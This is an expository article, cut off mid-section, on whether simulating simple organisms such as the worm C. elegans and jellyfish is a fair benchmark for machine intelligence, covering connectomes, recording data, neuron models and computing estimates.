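# Simulating a Whole Organism as a Benchmark for Machine Intelligence

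## The argument from simple organisms, and the terms it uses

Simulating a whole organism means building a computer model of an animal or a cell that behaves as the living one does. Biologists have worked towards such models since the 1990s, mostly on the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a soil animal one millimetre long with 302 neurons (nerve cells), and later on fruit flies, fish larvae and single cells. People debating artificial intelligence (AI) also use these projects as a yardstick. Some sceptics point out that nobody can yet simulate a worm, and infer that a machine with human-level intelligence must be far off. Others answer that a machine can be intelligent without simulating any organism.

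The best-known version of the argument appears in *Can Machines Be Conscious?*, an article by the neuroscientists Koch and Tononi (2008) for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. They offered the worm as a "sobering lesson". Scientists had mapped its 302 neurons in 1986, along with roughly 6,000 chemical synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes a chemical signal to another. More than two decades later there was "still no working model of how this minimal nervous system functions". A human brain, by their figures, has about 100 billion neurons and a couple of hundred trillion synapses. The strengths of those synapses change constantly, and a model would need millions of parameters whose values are only vaguely known. They concluded that simulating such a network in the hope of seeing consciousness emerge "will not happen in the foreseeable future".

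This claim is narrower than later uses of it suggest. Koch and Tononi were writing about a conscious machine, and did not claim that a worm must be simulated before a capable machine can be built. They used the worm to argue against one way of building a conscious machine, which was to copy the mammalian brain. In the same article they recommended starting with a simplified, mammal-like architecture and evolving it. They expected conscious machines to arrive eventually. They also distinguished consciousness from intelligence, noting that the chess computer Deep Blue had reached human-level performance at a narrow task without any sign of being conscious.

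Later writers gradually broadened the point. Big Think's *Attention Ray Kurzweil*, an undated article addressed to the futurist who forecasts mind uploading, asks how anyone who cannot simulate 302 neurons can hope to simulate 100 billion. It concludes only that a comprehensive human brain simulation, and therefore uploading, will not happen in the near future. Indiana Public Media (2019) calls biologists' trouble with the worm "an excellent case in point" in a piece on the singularity, the supposed moment when machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence. Mind Matters' *Stretton's Paradox* (2020) takes up a phrase from the technology writer George Gilder and concludes that the more we learn, even about a worm, the less we "know". John Horgan, in Scientific American's *Artificial brains are imminent...not!*, does not mention the worm, but moves from the defects of two brain simulations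 to dismissing Kurzweil's forecast that computers would surpass human cognitive power, along with the old promises of the AI pioneers Marvin Minsky and Herbert Simon.

People who build worm models accept much of this reasoning. OpenWorm, an open-source project launched in 2011 to make a digital *C. elegans*, states in its documentation that anyone who fails at the worm's "humble scale" will never succeed at the scale of the human brain. Popular Science's *OpenWorm Is An Open-Source Virtual Worm, Accurate In Every Way* (2013) quoted the project's slogan, "We must crawl before we can walk!" OpenWorm therefore begins with the worm, while the sceptic uses the same premise to doubt all the more ambitious projects meant to follow it.

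### The steps of the argument

Written out in full, with the steps that people usually leave unstated, the argument against AI goes like this:

1. *C. elegans* has one of the simplest nervous systems in nature, and biologists have had its wiring diagram since 1986.
2. Nobody has built a model of that nervous system that works as the animal's does.
3. A human brain has roughly 300 million times as many neurons.
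4. People who cannot simulate a small nervous system cannot simulate a far larger one.
5. So nobody will simulate a human brain soon.
6. A machine as intelligent as a human would have to contain a simulated human brain, or at least rest on the knowledge that such a simulation requires.
7. So nobody will build human-level AI soon.

Koch and Tononi stop at step 5, and so does Big Think. AI in general enters only at step 6, where "we cannot simulate it" becomes "we cannot build something as intelligent". Horgan gets across without stating the premise, because he uses one phrase, "artificial brains", both for simulations of neural tissue and for the thinking machines that Minsky and Simon foretold. (Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith do argue the point openly, in a book-length case that human-level AI is impossible.)

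*Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* accepts the worm evidence in full but rejects the step to AI. The essay is more pessimistic than Koch and Tononi, and doubts that scientists will in the foreseeable future understand everything that even the simplest worm nervous system does. But it argues that this doesn't make AGI (artificial general intelligence, a single system able to do most of what a human mind can) hard to build, because an engineer who takes ideas from the brain needs its high-level data structures and algorithms and can ignore how living cells carry them out.

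The premises about the worm hold up better, though not perfectly. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons (2025) phrases the critics' objection as "Still no convincing digital worm" and partly concedes it, writing that models of the worm now exist but that their range of behaviour "remains limited and often inaccurate". The second premise therefore still holds, though in a weaker form than in 2008.

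A larger nervous system is harder to simulate in most respects but not all, so the argument is wrong to treat neuron count as an exact guide to difficulty. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), a survey of the field that Schons also led, found that experimenters have recorded activity across about 80% of the brain of a larval zebrafish, which has some 100,000 neurons. In the worm, which has 300, they have recorded about 50% of the neurons. One reason is that the worm squirms constantly, which makes individual cells hard to track.

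### Simulation and emulation

The word "simulate" causes more confusion than any of the numbers. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* adopts a distinction that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom drew in their 2008 roadmap for copying whole brains in software. A *simulation* matches the target system's outputs when given the same inputs and starting conditions, but need not reproduce its internal workings. An *emulation* matches the outputs by carrying out the same internal causal dynamics, at a chosen level of biophysical detail.

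The survey's example is a large language model, a program that learns to predict text, trained on one person's diary. Such a model can imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make up something plausible. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none. The difference is due to an information bottleneck. A diary holds far less information than is needed to determine the state of the writer's brain, so many different internal mechanisms could have produced the same pages.

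Sceptics who complain that nobody has simulated the worm mean that nobody has emulated it. A program that reproduced only the worm's wriggle would not satisfy them, and it shouldn't. But a machine that does a person's intellectual work only has to produce the right outputs, so a simulation in the survey's sense might be enough. Schons classes large language models as "widely successful brain simulation models" and judges that they already surpass humans in many cognitive tasks, despite having very little in common with brain tissue. The sceptics are therefore using a failure at emulation to draw a conclusion about something that may not need emulation.

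A sceptic can reply that the diary model breaks down when it meets something unfamiliar, and that coping with the unfamiliar is a large part of intelligence. This is a serious objection, but the diary model lacks one person's private history, and whether a model trained on an enormous range of text can handle new problems is a separate question. Researchers can test that by giving the model new problems, but no result about worms will settle it.

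How would anyone tell an emulation from a good simulation, if the outputs look alike? The survey sets a floor, which it names the *minimal brain emulation*. On its website Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, give the requirements in a sentence, and Schons's guide has a stricter list for what he calls a biologically faithful emulation. The two differ a good deal:

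| | Minimal brain emulation (Zanichelli and colleagues) | Biologically faithful emulation (Schons) |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons covered | approximately all | all |
| Wiring | accurate connectome at the level of synapses | verified wiring diagram |
| Cell types | a diversity of types | diverse types, including cells other than neurons |
| Model of each neuron | at least a point neuron (no internal parts) | several compartments per neuron |
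| Timing | the timescale of neuronal spikes | milliseconds |
| Learning | no requirement | full growth and pruning of connections |
| Neuromodulators (chemicals that alter how whole circuits respond) | no requirement | interacting systems with feedback |
| Body | no requirement | virtual body |

A model that never learns anything could pass the minimal test. Passing also doesn't show that a model is accurate. The survey treats faithfulness, meaning how closely a model's predictions match a real animal, as a separate quantity that still has to be measured.

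The survey also sets a threshold for "whole brain", but its two versions differ. The full text requires at least 90% of the neurons in the target brain, while the website requires at least 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. For the worm's 302 neurons, the 90% rule means at least 272. A well-publicised worm model from Beijing in 2024 had 136, according to *The biggest mystery in neuroscience, according to me*, which is well short of either threshold.

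### From a wiring diagram to a running model

A neuron keeps a voltage across its outer membrane, and signals from other cells raise or lower it. In many neurons, once the voltage crosses a threshold, the cell fires a brief electrical pulse, or spike. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts reduced this to a logic device that either turns on or does not. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) recounts that they were trying to describe the nervous system and accidentally laid the foundation of artificial intelligence. Today's artificial neural networks descend from this drastically simplified model of a biological neuron.

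Neurons meet at synapses, where the sending cell releases chemical messengers at a presynaptic site and the receiving cell picks them up at a postsynaptic site. A *connectome* is a map of which neurons connect to which, and by how many synapses. Experimenters can already use such a map. Scientific American's *The Connectome Debate* describes a researcher who disables a neuron near the worm's head, finds that the animal no longer moves towards food, and can look up every cell that neuron connects to. Counts of the worm's connections range from about 5,000 to over 8,000, partly because writers count different things. The 1986 map had about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 junctions between nerve and muscle, and 600 gap junctions, where current passes directly between cells.

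To make the map run, a modeller has to add equations for the cells. One of the simplest that still produces spikes is the *leaky integrate-and-fire* neuron, which is a point neuron in the terms of the table above:

τ · dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + R · I

Here V is the neuron's voltage, V₀ its resting voltage, I the incoming current and R the membrane's resistance. The time constant τ sets how quickly charge leaks away. When V reaches a threshold θ, the neuron fires and V drops back to V₀.

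Take typical textbook values: V₀ = −65 millivolts, θ = −50 millivolts, R = 10 megohms and τ = 20 milliseconds. Feed in a steady current of 2 nanoamperes. Then R · I is 20 millivolts, so the voltage climbs from −65 towards −45 and crosses the threshold on the way. Solving the equation gives

V(t) = −65 + 20 · (1 − e^(−t/20))

with t in milliseconds. This reaches −50 when e^(−t/20) = 1/4, which is at t = 20 · ln 4, or about 27.7 milliseconds. The neuron fires, resets and starts again, at about 36 spikes a second. Now halve the current to 1 nanoampere. The voltage levels off at −55, below the threshold, and the neuron never fires at all.

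In a network, the current I is a sum over synapses, each with its own strength and a sign that depends on whether it excites or inhibits the receiving cell. A twofold difference in strength can determine whether a cell fires 36 times a second or not at all. A wiring diagram alone doesn't give the strengths, the signs, or each cell's R, τ and θ. A modeller can guess the strengths from the number or size of the synapses, but the other values have to come from recordings or from fitting. This largely explains why biologists could have the worm's wiring diagram for decades without a working simulation of it.

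*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* compares a complete scan of a brain, including connections and their strengths, to having the weights of an artificial neural network, and treats making it work as a separate problem. The 1986 map supplied less than such a scan. Biologists also think that only a few of the worm's neurons spike and that many of the others use smoothly graded signals, so the equation above suits a fly or a mouse better than the worm.

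A computer solves the equation in small steps. With steps of 1 millisecond, the first raises V by (1/20) · 20 = 1 millivolt, to −64, and the second by (1/20) · 19 = 0.95 millivolts, to −63.05. Each step takes only about half a dozen arithmetic operations. One such operation on decimal numbers is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and computer speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). At 1,000 steps per second, simulating a single bare neuron in real time takes about 6,000 FLOP/s.

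Adding synapses, finer time steps and more detailed cells increases the computation needed. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* puts the requirement for simulating a mouse neuron at between 0.3 and 4 million FLOP/s, and Schons gives a general range of 1 to 10 million operations a second for a neuron with its synapses. At the top of that range, the worm's 302 neurons would need about 3 billion operations a second. Schons notes that a modern laptop can comfortably run a model of an insect's brain, which has several hundred times as many neurons as the worm.

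### What a simulated organism could measure

A benchmark is a task whose score people use to track some ability. It is valid if the score rises when, and only when, the ability does. A thermometer next to a radiator is not a valid measure of a room's temperature, because its reading goes up while the room stays cold. Writers who cite the worm as a benchmark rarely name the ability they want to track. They could mean at least four, and the worm is a better benchmark for some than for others.

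Computing power is the easiest explanation to dismiss. If a laptop has speed to spare, a lack of speed cannot be why there is no faithful simulation of a worm. Speed and memory do matter for mammalian brains, but how much they require is very uncertain. The estimate for a mouse brain is around 0.1 petaFLOP/s (a petaFLOP/s is a million billion operations a second) in the full text of the 2025 survey, but roughly 5 to 10 on the website of Zanichelli and colleagues.

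A simulated worm is a much better measure of how well scientists understand worms, which is how OpenWorm intended to use it. The danger is that a model may only replay its training data. Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* guards against this with two requirements. The simulated worm should respond as the real animal would to a *perturbation*, a deliberate disturbance such as a poke or a flash of light. It should also keep acting like a nematode when left running, instead of accumulating errors. A model with the wrong mechanism can match recordings of undisturbed animals, but it will probably make wrong predictions when an experimenter silences a neuron that matters in the animal but not in the model. The protection is imperfect, because someone with enough recordings of perturbed worms could train an opaque network to predict those as well, and get a high score without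 much insight into the animal.

The sceptics want the worm to measure progress towards human-level AI. For this they need an *ordering claim*, which is that simulating simple organisms must come before human-level AI. On the evidence so far, the worm fails as a benchmark of this progress. AI systems improved enormously between 2008 and 2025, while worm models improved a little. Worm models could also improve without any advance in AI. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* attributes the disappointments of earlier worm projects to immature tools for recording and disturbing neurons, so better microscopes could be enough to produce a good worm model.

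Defenders of the ordering claim can say that today's systems are not yet human-level, and that what they lack is what researchers would learn from simulating the worm. Nobody can refute this before human-level AI exists. But defenders who argue this can no longer use the worm to judge how far away such AI is, because AI can evidently advance a great deal without progress in simulating the worm.

The last thing the benchmark might measure is the research ability of an AI system asked to build the simulation. The system need not resemble a brain. Success would be impressive if the system did the work itself rather than adapting a published model. Failure would be harder to interpret, because no laboratory has yet recorded 90% of a worm's neurons at once, and a first-rate scientist with the existing data might fail too. A fair test would have to give human experts the same data and time, or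 let the AI system order new experiments.

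## The nematode worm Caenorhabditis elegans

### The animal and its wiring diagram

*C. elegans* eats bacteria and lives for about two weeks. Most individuals are hermaphrodites with 302 neurons. Males have about 80 more, mainly for mating. A hermaphrodite has 188 of its neurons in its head. The rest lie along the body, where many drive muscles.

The worm has a wide range of behaviours for an animal with so few neurons. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* describes how a feeding worm switches between roaming (fast, with few turns) and dwelling (slow, with many turns). If an experimenter removes the food, the worm searches nearby with sharp turns and then ranges more widely. It follows chemical gradients towards salt, returns to a preferred temperature, and sleeps while it moults or after stress. It also learns, becoming more attracted to odours it has met together with food and avoiding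 smells and temperatures it associates with harm. In *The biggest mystery in neuroscience, according to me*, a worm researcher adds that even genetic clones differ: some are fast, some are sleepy, and some like to stay next to walls.

John White and his colleagues in Sydney Brenner's research group spent about 15 years on the wiring diagram they published in 1986. Their computer, which had 64 kilobytes of memory, was inadequate for the task, so they traced the neurons by hand, with coloured pens, through printed electron micrographs of thin slices. Their map combined connections from five animals (three adult hermaphrodites, a larva and an adult male), so no single worm had exactly that wiring.

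Later teams had produced about ten maps, each of a single worm, by 2025. In 2019 Cook and colleagues remapped both sexes and estimated the strength of each synapse from the number of consecutive slices it spans. The single-worm maps show that two hermaphrodites of the same age can differ in 40 to 50% of their synaptic connections, even though largely the same neurons touch each other in both. Nobody yet knows how much these differences matter for a simulation.

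### Attempts from 1991 to 2024

Ernst Niebur and Paul Erdös published a biophysical model of the worm's crawling in 1991. Later that decade, teams at the University of Oregon and at Sony in Japan planned more ambitious models based on White's map, but according to Asterisk, neither project really got started.

The Virtual C. elegans project at Hiroshima University got further and in 2004 published a working model of the circuits that control movement. The team took the connections from the map but had no measurements of the cells' electrical properties, so they used machine learning to search for values that would make the simulated worm respond to a virtual poke on the head as a real one does. The model responded correctly but did little else. Many different sets of values could produce the same response, so this one behaviour is not enough to tell which set the real worm has.

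OpenWorm followed in 2011. Its aim, according to *OpenWorm* (Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues, 2014), was to understand how the worm's behaviour emerges from its physiology. The software has two main parts. The first, c302, builds a network of model neurons from the wiring diagram at a level of detail the user picks, from integrate-and-fire cells at the simplest to cells with many compartments and ion channels (the pores that carry current across a membrane) at the most detailed. The second, Sibernetic, simulates the body and the fluid or gel around it. One attraction of this approach, according to a later overview also called *OpenWorm*, is that a user can delete connections in the model and watch what changes.

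OpenWorm had good data on the connections between neurons but very little on their electrical properties. Experimenters had recorded currents through only a small subset of the worm's ion channels, so the modellers inferred many values from related channels in other species. As of 2018, signals in the model passed from the neurons to the body but not back, so the simulated worm could not sense its surroundings. It crawls, but does not follow smells, seek out a temperature or learn. OpenWorm's *Modeling Phase Roadmap* now lists a coupled simulation of 302 neurons and a body of about 100,000 particles as achieved. However, the run covers 15 milliseconds of locomotion, far less time than a single wave of the body takes. OpenWorm's *DD002*, a design document for the neural circuit, uses a generic cell template with four ion channels, whereas real worm neurons are highly specialised. According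 to Asterisk in 2025, a lack of data had kept OpenWorm from making substantial progress in ten years towards a scientific simulation of the whole brain.

David Dalrymple had seen that problem early. In his Nemaload project at MIT, also from 2011, he planned to use optogenetics, a technique for controlling neurons with light, to disturb living worms many thousands of times and record how their brains responded. He wrote that year that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem were still open in 2020, but he abandoned the project in 2012.

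Shlizerman and Kim (2019) presented Dynamic Worm, a model in which 279 neurons drive muscles and posture, at the 28th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting. Forces on the body also alter the neurons' activity, a feedback that OpenWorm lacked. They tested the model by injecting current into chosen neurons and pushing on the simulated body, and it produced typical crawling movements.

BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues in Beijing published in 2024, simulates the worm's brain, body and surroundings in a closed loop. It models 136 neurons, using compartments less than two micrometres long and 14 types of ion channel. The body has 96 muscles, and the simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical much as a real one does. The team checked their single-cell models against electrical recordings from five real neurons. They assigned values to the other 131 cells by grouping them with neurons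 of similar function.

The team used an optimiser to adjust the model's synapses until the correlations among simulated neurons resembled those in recordings of real worms, without strictly requiring the synapses to match what biologists know about each cell's transmitter. The remaining mean squared error was 0.076. Its square root is about 0.28, so a typical correlation, on a scale from −1 to 1, is still off by a good deal, even for the kind of data used in the fitting. Deleting synapses and neurites (the cells' long extensions) from the model impaired its forward movement, but this is a weak test because most networks would work badly without their synapses.

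BAAIWorm does not learn, and the only movement it reproduces is zigzagging. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) therefore classifies it as a model of one kind of behaviour, not a digital twin of the worm's whole nervous system.

### What the wiring diagram leaves out

In the many worm neurons that use graded signals, transmitter release rises smoothly with voltage. A common way to write the current that a sending cell at voltage V₁ causes in a receiving cell at voltage V₂ is

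I = w · s(V₁) · (E − V₂), with s(V₁) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(V₁ − h)))

Here w is the strength of the synapse. The function s gives transmitter release as a fraction of its maximum. The value of s is one half when V₁ equals h, and β sets how steeply s rises. E is the voltage towards which the synapse pulls the receiving cell, and it depends on that cell's receptors.

Suppose the receiving cell is at −50 millivolts. If E is 0, the bracket is +50 and the synapse excites the cell. If E is −70, the bracket is −20 and the synapse inhibits it. Release also depends on the steepness, β. When the sending cell is 10 millivolts above h, release is 73% of the maximum if β is 0.1 per millivolt, and over 99% if β is 0.5. The connectome shows which pairs of cells need such an equation and gives a rough estimate of w, but it doesn't provide E, β or h.

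Modellers often use the genes active in each cell to infer whether a synapse is excitatory or inhibitory, but this inference can be wrong. The worm's AFD neuron has the machinery to inhibit its partner AIY with the transmitter glutamate, but in practice it excites AIY because it also releases a neuropeptide, a small protein-like signalling molecule.

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured such effects directly. They bred worms whose neurons respond to a pulse of light and glow when calcium flows into them, a sign of activity. Every 30 seconds they stimulated one neuron with a laser and filmed the others. They recorded each of 113 worms for up to 40 minutes. This allowed at most 80 stimulations per worm, too few to map all the pairs, so they pooled the recordings. The combined data covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about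 two thirds of the 188 × 187 = 35,156 ordered pairs among the 188 head neurons.

Only 1,310 pairs, or 6%, passed a strict test for a reliable response. For many of the remaining pairs, there was too little evidence to tell whether one neuron responded to the other. The comparison with the wiring diagram matters more for simulation. Directly connected neurons were more likely to respond to each other than distant ones. But a large share of the directly connected pairs passed a separate test for reliably not responding, and some pairs responded strongly even though the wiring predicted almost no response.

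To make the comparison fair, Randi and colleagues built a model from the connectome in which signals could travel along every path, and they inferred the signs of the connections from gene activity. They scored its predictions with R², which equals 1 for perfect agreement. The score was below zero, so the model did worse than predicting the same average response for every pair of neurons. They then fitted the strengths and signs to the data, using only connections in the diagram. The match improved but remained poor. This suggests that unknown strengths and signs explain only part of the mismatch, and that some signals travel by routes missing from the diagram.

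Neuropeptides provide such a route. A neuron can release them into the surrounding fluid, where they drift to any cell with the right receptor, whether or not a synapse connects the two cells. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment with 18 mutant worms that release neuropeptides poorly. Signals in the mutants agreed better with the wiring diagram, though still not well. The researchers also stimulated RID, a neuron with few and weak outgoing synapses. In normal worms, three types of neuron responded strongly, though none is directly connected to RID. In the mutants, these responses shrank or vanished. A screen of all neuron pairs found 53 that seem to communicate by neuropeptides alone. Some of the effects appeared in less than a second, as fast as many synaptic ones.

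The worms in this experiment were immobile during recording, and the added genes made the strain sluggish. Off the microscope, it moved at 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres a second, compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms. The connectome model also relies on assumptions about timing that could be wrong. But the main finding is fairly secure, because the silent synapses and the responses to RID do not depend on any model. The measured atlas was also better than the connectome model at predicting which neurons' activity rises and falls together in undisturbed worms.

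Biologists are now mapping this chemical signalling too, and have matched 461 pairs of neuropeptide and receptor in the worm. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* combines such matches with gene activity data to draft a second wiring diagram, which is dense and has several hubs among little-studied neurons. Valverde-Albacete (2026), in *Every route counts, but some count more*, treats the working network as a changing mixture of five layers: electrical, synaptic, monoamine (dopamine, serotonin and similar messengers), neuropeptide and hormonal. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, no simulation of the worm had yet included neuropeptides.

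*Benchmarking the Connectomes of Caenorhabditis elegans within the Reservoir Computing Framework* (Nichele, 2026) tested whether the worm's wiring pattern is useful for computation on its own. In reservoir computing, a fixed network transforms the input, and the developer trains only a small module that reads the result. Worm connectomes often performed worse as the fixed network than randomised wiring of the same size. This suggests that copying the wiring without the cells gives an engineer no automatic advantage. It does not show that the wiring is useless to the worm, because the outcome depended heavily on the set-up and the units were simple artificial ones.

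### How much of a worm anyone has recorded

Atanas and colleagues (2023) recorded about 60 freely moving worms for 16 minutes each, which is less than a thousandth of a worm's life. They followed roughly 150 head neurons at a time, or half of the nervous system, and captured a three-dimensional image every 0.6 seconds. A modeller who fits a network to these data has to guess what the other half of the neurons were doing. If the activity of two recorded cells rises together, one may be driving the other, or an unrecorded cell may be driving both.

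Simeon and colleagues (2024) tested how well neural activity could be predicted from recordings alone, without modelling the biology of the cells. They pooled data from 284 worms, some crawling, some immobilised and some asleep, and trained several kinds of artificial neural network to predict the next moment of activity from the preceding ones. They trained the networks on the first half of each recording and tested them on the second. The predictions remained accurate for 20 to 30 steps of about 0.7 seconds each, or 14 to 21 seconds.

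For one type of network, each doubling of the data cut the error by a factor of 1.57. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* uses this trend to estimate how much data is needed to predict 180 steps, about two minutes, instead of the baseline of 20. If the prediction horizon lengthens in proportion as the error shrinks, a ninefold increase requires ln 9 / ln 1.57, or about 4.9 doublings, which means nearly 30 times the data. The report estimates that this would require roughly 8,400 worms. The trend may not hold for five doublings beyond the existing data, and even if it did, the simulation would have no senses or body.

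Existing datasets also came from different worms, which makes it hard to combine data on molecules, wiring and activity in one model. More recordings of the same kind would not solve this. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience: The time for it is now* points out the problem and calls for several kinds of experiment on the same animal, repeated across many animals. In 2023, Haspel and colleagues proposed stimulating neurons systematically until they knew the input and output of every one, which they expected to take thousands of hours of experiments.

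Asterisk argues that the tools for this now exist. That may be right, since Randi and colleagues carried out much of what Dalrymple had planned. But confident forecasts about the worm have a poor record, and the worm researcher quoted above jokes that every five years somebody promises a full simulation within a decade. She also doubts that more data will be enough, because she suspects that nervous systems are not much like circuits. If she is right, modellers lack a theory as well as measurements. Her article cites a 2017 paper in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording concluded that the usual methods of neuroscience would fail to explain a microprocessor. But they had a complete running simulation of the chip, so a working copy does not require that kind of understanding if someone has measured all the parts.

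### Models of 2025 and 2026

Modellers have recently taken more care to represent graded signals and to test their models against stimulation experiments. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, from December 2025, covers a core group of neurons that control forward and backward movement. Its modellers stimulated one simulated neuron at a time and compared the resulting map with the one Randi and colleagues had measured, a test nobody could have run before 2023. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, from September 2026, uses graded voltages to model the nervous system outside the feeding organ. Its connection strengths still come from anatomy, so it is also limited by the poor match between anatomy and measured signals.

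Other groups work around the missing neurons. *Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics* (2026) describes a model that predicts a worm's movement from its recorded neural activity, and its neural activity from its posture. Because each experiment captures only some of the neurons, the model treats them as independent of one another once the worm's behaviour is known. This assumption makes the problem manageable, and the model works on recordings held back from training. But because the model has no connections between neurons, it can't predict on its own how silencing one neuron would affect the others.

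New data are arriving slowly. *CalM* (2026), a general-purpose model of neural recordings, was trained mainly on recordings of 273,770 mouse neurons and evaluated on worms with the 2023 Atanas recordings. *CAPT* (2026), a similar project, cites a 2026 dataset of whole-brain imaging in freely moving worms as they encounter and avoid a copper barrier.

*EurekaBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can make scientific discoveries, includes six worm problems in which the agent experiments on OpenWorm's c302 by injecting current, cutting connections or changing their strengths. An agent that does well has learned something about c302, but what it learned may not hold for a living worm.

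### The computing a worm needs

At the 2025 report's low and high figures for a mouse neuron, 300 neurons need, in turn,

300 × 0.3 million = 90 million FLOP/s

300 × 4 million = 1.2 billion FLOP/s

If each neuron needs 15 to 30 kilobytes, as estimated for the mouse, the whole network fits into 4.5 to 9 megabytes of memory. An ordinary graphics card performs over 10 trillion operations a second, more than 8,000 times the upper estimate of what the simulation needs.

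A worm neuron might need a more detailed model than a mouse neuron does. If every worm neuron had an extension as long as the body, one millimetre, dividing it into two-micrometre pieces would give 500 compartments per cell. If each compartment needed as much computation as a whole mouse neuron, the total would be 600 billion FLOP/s, still well within the capacity of the same card. The body can require more computation than the brain if it is built from 100,000 particles, as in OpenWorm. BAAIWorm uses a coarser body and runs its physics in real time at 30 frames a second. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) moves part of the neural simulation onto a neuromorphic chip, a processor that imitates networks of neurons.

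Fitting a model takes far more computation than running it once, because the computer has to try many settings. Take a million trials, each as long as one of the 16-minute recordings:

1,000,000 × 960 seconds × 1.2 billion FLOP/s ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

The card would finish in about 32 hours if it ran at full speed. The search would probably find many settings that match the recording about equally well, and a faster computer would only find more of them. Researchers would need new measurements from the worms to choose between them. The lack of a whole-worm simulation is therefore very weak evidence about whether computers are fast enough for anything else.

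### From 300 neurons to 86 billion

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, 287 million times as many as the worm. But if the main obstacle is data, this ratio matters less than how hard it is to measure each cell and how much of what is learned about one cell applies to others.

The human brain is clearly harder to measure than the worm's. According to Asterisk, current optical microscopes can see about 750 micrometres into living tissue, so experimenters can image the whole brain of a worm, a fly or a young zebrafish, but only the outer layers of a mouse's. This limit is a good reason to expect no emulation of a human brain soon, and it would be just as good a reason even if someone had already simulated the worm perfectly.

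Knowledge of one neuron may be harder to carry over to others in the worm than in humans. People who think the worm has little relevance to AI have argued that small nervous systems are harder per neuron, because evolution can specialise every cell. Genome size gives a rough bound on this specialisation. The worm has about 100 million base pairs of DNA, and each can store two bits, so its genome could hold up to 660,000 bits per neuron. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, or 0.07 bits per neuron. Human genes therefore can't specify neurons one by one and have to reuse the same designs across huge numbers of cells. Working out one such design would tell us a good deal about millions of neurons, whereas most types of neuron in the worm consist of a single left and right pair.

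Some of the biology supports this. The receiving side of a worm's synapse has about half as many kinds of protein as a mammal's, although the worm's nervous system is hundreds of millions of times smaller than ours. Randi and colleagues suggest that neuropeptides, which carry signals by drifting between cells, may suit the worm especially well because it is so small, and that the size of mammalian brains may limit how fast and how far such signals travel. If so, wiring diagrams could be a better guide to mammals than to worms.

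Most DNA in both species has nothing to do with telling neurons apart, however, so the true gap could be much smaller. Experience also makes human neurons differ in ways the genome does not record. A copy of a particular person would need those differences, so the argument is more useful for building a generic brain than for uploading a specific one. Even if each worm neuron were 1,000 times harder to simulate than a human one, simulating the human brain would still take 287,000 times as much work, unless reusing designs saved most of it. A sceptic could add that people discover a system's awkward details only by trying to build it, so a theoretical argument about genomes should shift estimates only a little.

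The worm's peculiarities also weaken the extrapolation. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* lists graded signals and heavy use of chemical signalling outside synapses among the reasons why lessons from the worm may not transfer to other animals. If these reasons limit what a successful worm model would teach us about mammals, they also limit what we can learn from failed ones. People who train artificial neural networks don't face the worm modellers' problem, because they can read and change every connection strength in the system they are building.

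## The jellyfish

A jellyfish has a simple body, few behaviours and no brain, so it looks easier to simulate than a worm, but it has more neurons. *Jellyfish for the study of nervous system evolution and function* (Cunningham, Anderson and Weissbourd, 2024) gives a count of about 10,000 for *Clytia hemisphaerica*, a small transparent species, when it is a centimetre across. This is over 30 times as many as *C. elegans* has. Modellers have still arguably done better with jellyfish than with worms, at least for swimming, which suggests that neuron count does not determine difficulty.

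### How a nerve net controls a body

In many jellyfish the neurons spread across the bell in a loose mesh, or nerve net. A signal from one point travels through the mesh in all directions. George Romanes discovered much of this in the nineteenth century by cutting jellyfish. He found that a contraction usually begins at one of the rhopalia, small sense organs on the edge of the bell, and spreads around almost any pattern of cuts. He also saw a fast, strong wave that drives swimming and a second wave that travels at about half the speed and barely moves the muscles.

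Later researchers traced these waves to two separate nets in the moon jelly *Aurelia aurita* and its relatives. The motor nerve net carries the fast wave, at 45 to 100 centimetres a second, and the diffuse nerve net carries the slow one, at about 15 centimetres a second. A moon jelly usually has eight rhopalia, each containing a pacemaker that fires spontaneously. Whichever pacemaker fires first starts a wave in the motor net that resets the others, so the whole bell keeps one rhythm even though no single pacemaker always sets it.

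Other jellyfish have differently arranged nervous systems. In hydrozoans, the group that includes *Clytia*, most of the nervous system lies in rings around the edge of the bell. Biologists think these rings coordinate the rest of the animal, so a jellyfish can have something like a central nervous system without a brain. A tiny piece cut from a hydrozoan keeps pulsing, while most pieces of a moon jelly stop because they contain no rhopalium. Box jellyfish have one processing centre in each quadrant of the body, and according to *Setting the Pace*, nerve nets and a ring nerve carry signals between the centres.

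### The moon jelly, from ion channels to a swimming stroke

*From single neurons to behavior in the jellyfish Aurelia aurita* (Pallasdies, Goedeke and colleagues, 2019) presents the first network model of a jellyfish's nerve nets and connects it to muscles and a bell in simulated water.

They began with one neuron of the motor net. A leaky integrate-and-fire neuron has a threshold that the modeller puts in by hand. Theirs is a Hodgkin–Huxley model, in which spikes arise from ion channels that open and close as the voltage changes:

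C · dV/dt = I_syn − (I₁ + I₂ + I₃ + I₄ + I_leak)

C is the membrane's capacity to store charge, and I_syn is the current from synapses. Each of the four numbered currents has the form

I = g · p · (V − E)

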